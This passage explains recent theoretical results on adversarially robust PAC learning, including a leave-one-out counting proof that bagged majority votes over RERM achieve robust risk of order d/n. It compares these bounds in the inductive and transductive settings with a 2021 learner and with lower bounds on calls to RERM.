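Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same rate with another form of bagging. They keep each training example with probability 1/2, run RERM on the examples they keep, and take a majority vote over all 2ⁿ possible subsets. In the realizable setting, a short counting argument bounds the error.

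Take n + 1 labelled examples that some hypothesis labels without robust errors. Leave out each example in turn, train the vote on the other n, and check whether the adversary can make it mislabel the example left out. Let q be the number of examples on which the adversary succeeds. The proof shows that q is at most 60d, whatever the examples are:

1. *Fix the attacks.* For each of the q examples, choose one point z_i in U(x_i) that the vote trained without example i mislabels. These points stay the same for the rest of the proof.
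2. *Count errors for each point.* Half of all subsets of the n + 1 examples omit example i, and these are the subsets in the vote that mislabels z_i. At least half of their predictors must be wrong at z_i, which is at least a quarter of all subsets. Subsets that contain example i are never wrong at z_i, because RERM makes no robust errors on the data it receives.
3. *Count errors for each subset.* On average, then, a subset's predictor is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets have predictors that are wrong at q/5 or more points. If the share were smaller, the average would be below q/4 even if those predictors were wrong everywhere.
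4. *Find a common pattern.* Each predictor produces a pattern of right and wrong answers on the q points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most M = C(q, 0) + C(q, 1) + ... + C(q, d) different patterns. So some pattern with at least q/5 errors comes from at least a 1/(16M) share of all subsets.
5. *Compare with the subsets that could produce it.* Any subset that produces this pattern must omit every example on which the pattern has an error. At most a 2^{−q/5} share of subsets omit that many specified examples.

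The last two steps together give

2^{q/5} ≤ 16M.

The left side grows exponentially in q, while M grows only like a polynomial of degree d. The inequality fails once q exceeds 60d.

The argument holds for any adversary because the proof fixes the attacks after the data and the vote are known. The adversary is limited because each z_i has to fool many predictors at once, and every predictor it fools must have been trained without example i.

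The bound on q also bounds IR. If the n + 1 examples are independent draws from D, each of them serves equally well as a fresh test example for a vote trained on the others. The expected loss on each is IR_n, and the expected value of q is (n + 1) times that. Therefore

IR_n ≤ 60d/(n + 1)

for every distribution on which some hypothesis has zero robust risk. For d = 1 and n = 1,000 this is 60/1,001, or about 6%. For d = 1, M is simply q + 1, and solving 2^{q/5} ≤ 16(q + 1) directly gives q ≤ 48, which lowers the bound to 4.8%.

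The same count proves the 2022 conjecture. The proof directs each edge of the global graph towards the dataset whose label for z agrees with the vote trained on the shared examples. An example can then have an outgoing edge only if the vote makes a robust error when that example is left out, so no dataset has more than 60d examples with outgoing edges. The complexity measure is the largest n for which every way of directing the edges leaves some dataset with at least n/3 of these examples, so it is at most 180d. Montasser had already resolved the conjecture in August with the corresponding bound for resampling.

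### When no hypothesis has zero robust risk

For the agnostic setting, Montasser combines the August learner with a reduction from 2019. The resulting robust risk exceeds OPT_U by at most order √((d log² n + log(1/δ))/n). Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithm of n and obtain a bound that adapts to OPT_U. With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's robust risk is at most

OPT_U + C (√(OPT_U · (d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n),

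where C is a universal constant. When OPT_U is 0, only the term of order d/n remains. When OPT_U is 1%, the square root is a tenth of what it would be at the maximum value of 1.

A majority vote can err when only half of the predictors do, so the argument for the realizable case would bound the risk here only by about 2·OPT_U. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compute the share of predictors that vote "positive" at each point, and use held-out data to choose the threshold at which the learner outputs "positive".

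Averaging over thresholds shows why this avoids the factor 2. Suppose the threshold is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For a negative example, the adversary picks the perturbation with the largest share of positive votes and succeeds if that share reaches the threshold. If the largest share is 30%, the adversary succeeds with probability 0.3. So the robust risk averaged over thresholds equals the average share of wrong votes at the worst perturbation. Some threshold does at least as well as this average, and the learner can use the held-out data to find one that is nearly as good. The leave-one-out argument shows that the average share of wrong votes is close to OPT_U.

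### What this changes for the transductive setting

An inductive learner can label a perturbed test set one input at a time, with TR = IR for every m. The bound for the realizable setting therefore becomes

TR_{n,m} ≤ 60d/(n + 1),

and the agnostic bound carries over in the same way. Both use OPT_U as the benchmark. The 2021 transductive learner had achieved a linear rate only by competing with OPT₂, the best robust risk against the enlarged perturbation set. Linear dependence on d no longer requires this concession.

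The earlier threshold examples with γ = 0.1 show the difference. When clean inputs lie between 0 and 0.35 or between 0.65 and 1, the 2021 theorem allows an error of 2/7 however large the samples are, while the new bound goes to zero. When inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the 2021 bound tends to 0.8 and the new one to 0.2, which is the lowest error any learner can reach. The new bounds also hold for small test sets, even a single point, where the 2021 argument gives no guarantee.

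For sample sizes that occur in practice, however, the 2021 bound is smaller where it applies. With d = 1 and 1,000 training and test examples, it limits TR to about 1.2%, compared with 4.8% or 6% from the counting proof. The 2021 bound has a factor of log₂(2n) where the new bound has 60, and the logarithm does not reach 60 until n exceeds 10¹⁷. Hanneke and Shaeiri chose the constant 60 to keep the proof short, so these figures compare upper bounds, not the learners' actual errors.

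The rate d/n cannot be improved in general in either setting. If U(x) contains only x, robust learning is ordinary learning, for which every inductive learner has an error of at least order d/n on some realizable distribution, apart from trivial classes. For transductive learners, there are two cases:

- If m is at most n, the stand-in reduction for clean inputs turns a transductive learner into an inductive one with n + m − 1 training examples. That learner's error is at least of order d/(n + m), which is at least of order d/(2n).
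- If m is at least n, the lower bound of order d/n in *Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* applies directly.

For a realizable class of finite VC dimension d, IR and TR both have order d/n in the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets. The exponential gap of 2021 was between the bounds people could prove in the two settings.

### What the 2021 learner still offers

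The 2021 learner takes all its labels from a single hypothesis in the class, while both 2026 learners output votes that usually lie outside the class. The impossibility theorem of 2019 shows that an inductive learner cannot avoid this in general. Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper version for classes in which, for every majority vote, some hypothesis agrees with the vote wherever it is nearly unanimous. The 30-point class fails this condition, because a vote over all its hypotheses is positive and nearly unanimous at every point, but no hypothesis in the class is positive everywhere.

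In the transductive setting, one can make the vote proper for any class by replacing its labels with the closest list of labels that the class can produce. This at most doubles the error in the realizable setting, so a proper transductive learner can achieve a TR of at most 120d/(n + 1) with OPT_U as the benchmark. It needs an additional search through the class for every test set, which the 2021 learner does not need.

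The 2021 theorem also allows the adversary to perturb the training inputs. The 2026 proofs need clean training data because they treat every training example as a possible test example, which is valid only if the two come from the same distribution. An adversary that alters the training inputs after seeing the whole sample breaks this symmetry.

The amount of computation is harder to compare. The 2021 learner performs one search, for a hypothesis that meets its conditions on the training points and the test inputs. The 2026 learners call RERM many times, and Montasser proved that this is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only through RERM. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^{d+1} − 1 on which d* − 1 calls are not enough. Any learner limited to that many calls has, on some realizable problem, a robust risk above 1/5 with probability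 at least 1/3. For d = 10, 2,046 calls can be too few, no matter how much data the learner has or how it combines the hypotheses.

In Montasser's construction with d = 1, where d* = 3, at most one hypothesis is wrong at any perturbed point. Suppose two calls to RERM return f₁ and f₂. Let a be a point whose correct label is positive and where only f₁ is wrong, and let b be a point whose correct label is negative and where only f₂ is wrong. Then f₁ labels both points negative, and f₂ labels both positive. The learner needs to label a and b differently but has received nothing that distinguishes them. A third hypothesis would be right at both points, so the majority of the three would be too. For larger d, up to 2ᵈ − 1 hypotheses can be wrong at a point, so an even number of returned hypotheses can be split in the same way as long as there are fewer than 2^{d+1} − 1 of them.

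This lower bound does not imply that the 2021 learner needs less computation. The bound counts calls to RERM, which takes labelled examples, whereas the 2021 search must also satisfy conditions on test inputs whose labels are unknown. One such search could take longer than thousands of RERM calls. The 2021 learner must also repeat its search for every new test set, while a vote, once trained, can label any number of later inputs.

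The two results also make different assumptions about what the learner knows. The 2021 learner must know the class because it searches the class directly. On Montasser's hard problems, a learner that knew the class could determine the correct label of every perturbed point without any data or calls to RERM. The 2021 guarantee is also vacuous on these problems. Every hypothesis labels all clean points positive, but half of those points are negative. Since the enlarged perturbation set of a clean point includes the point itself, OPT₂ is at least 1/2, and the 2021 bound of 2·OPT₂ is at least 1.
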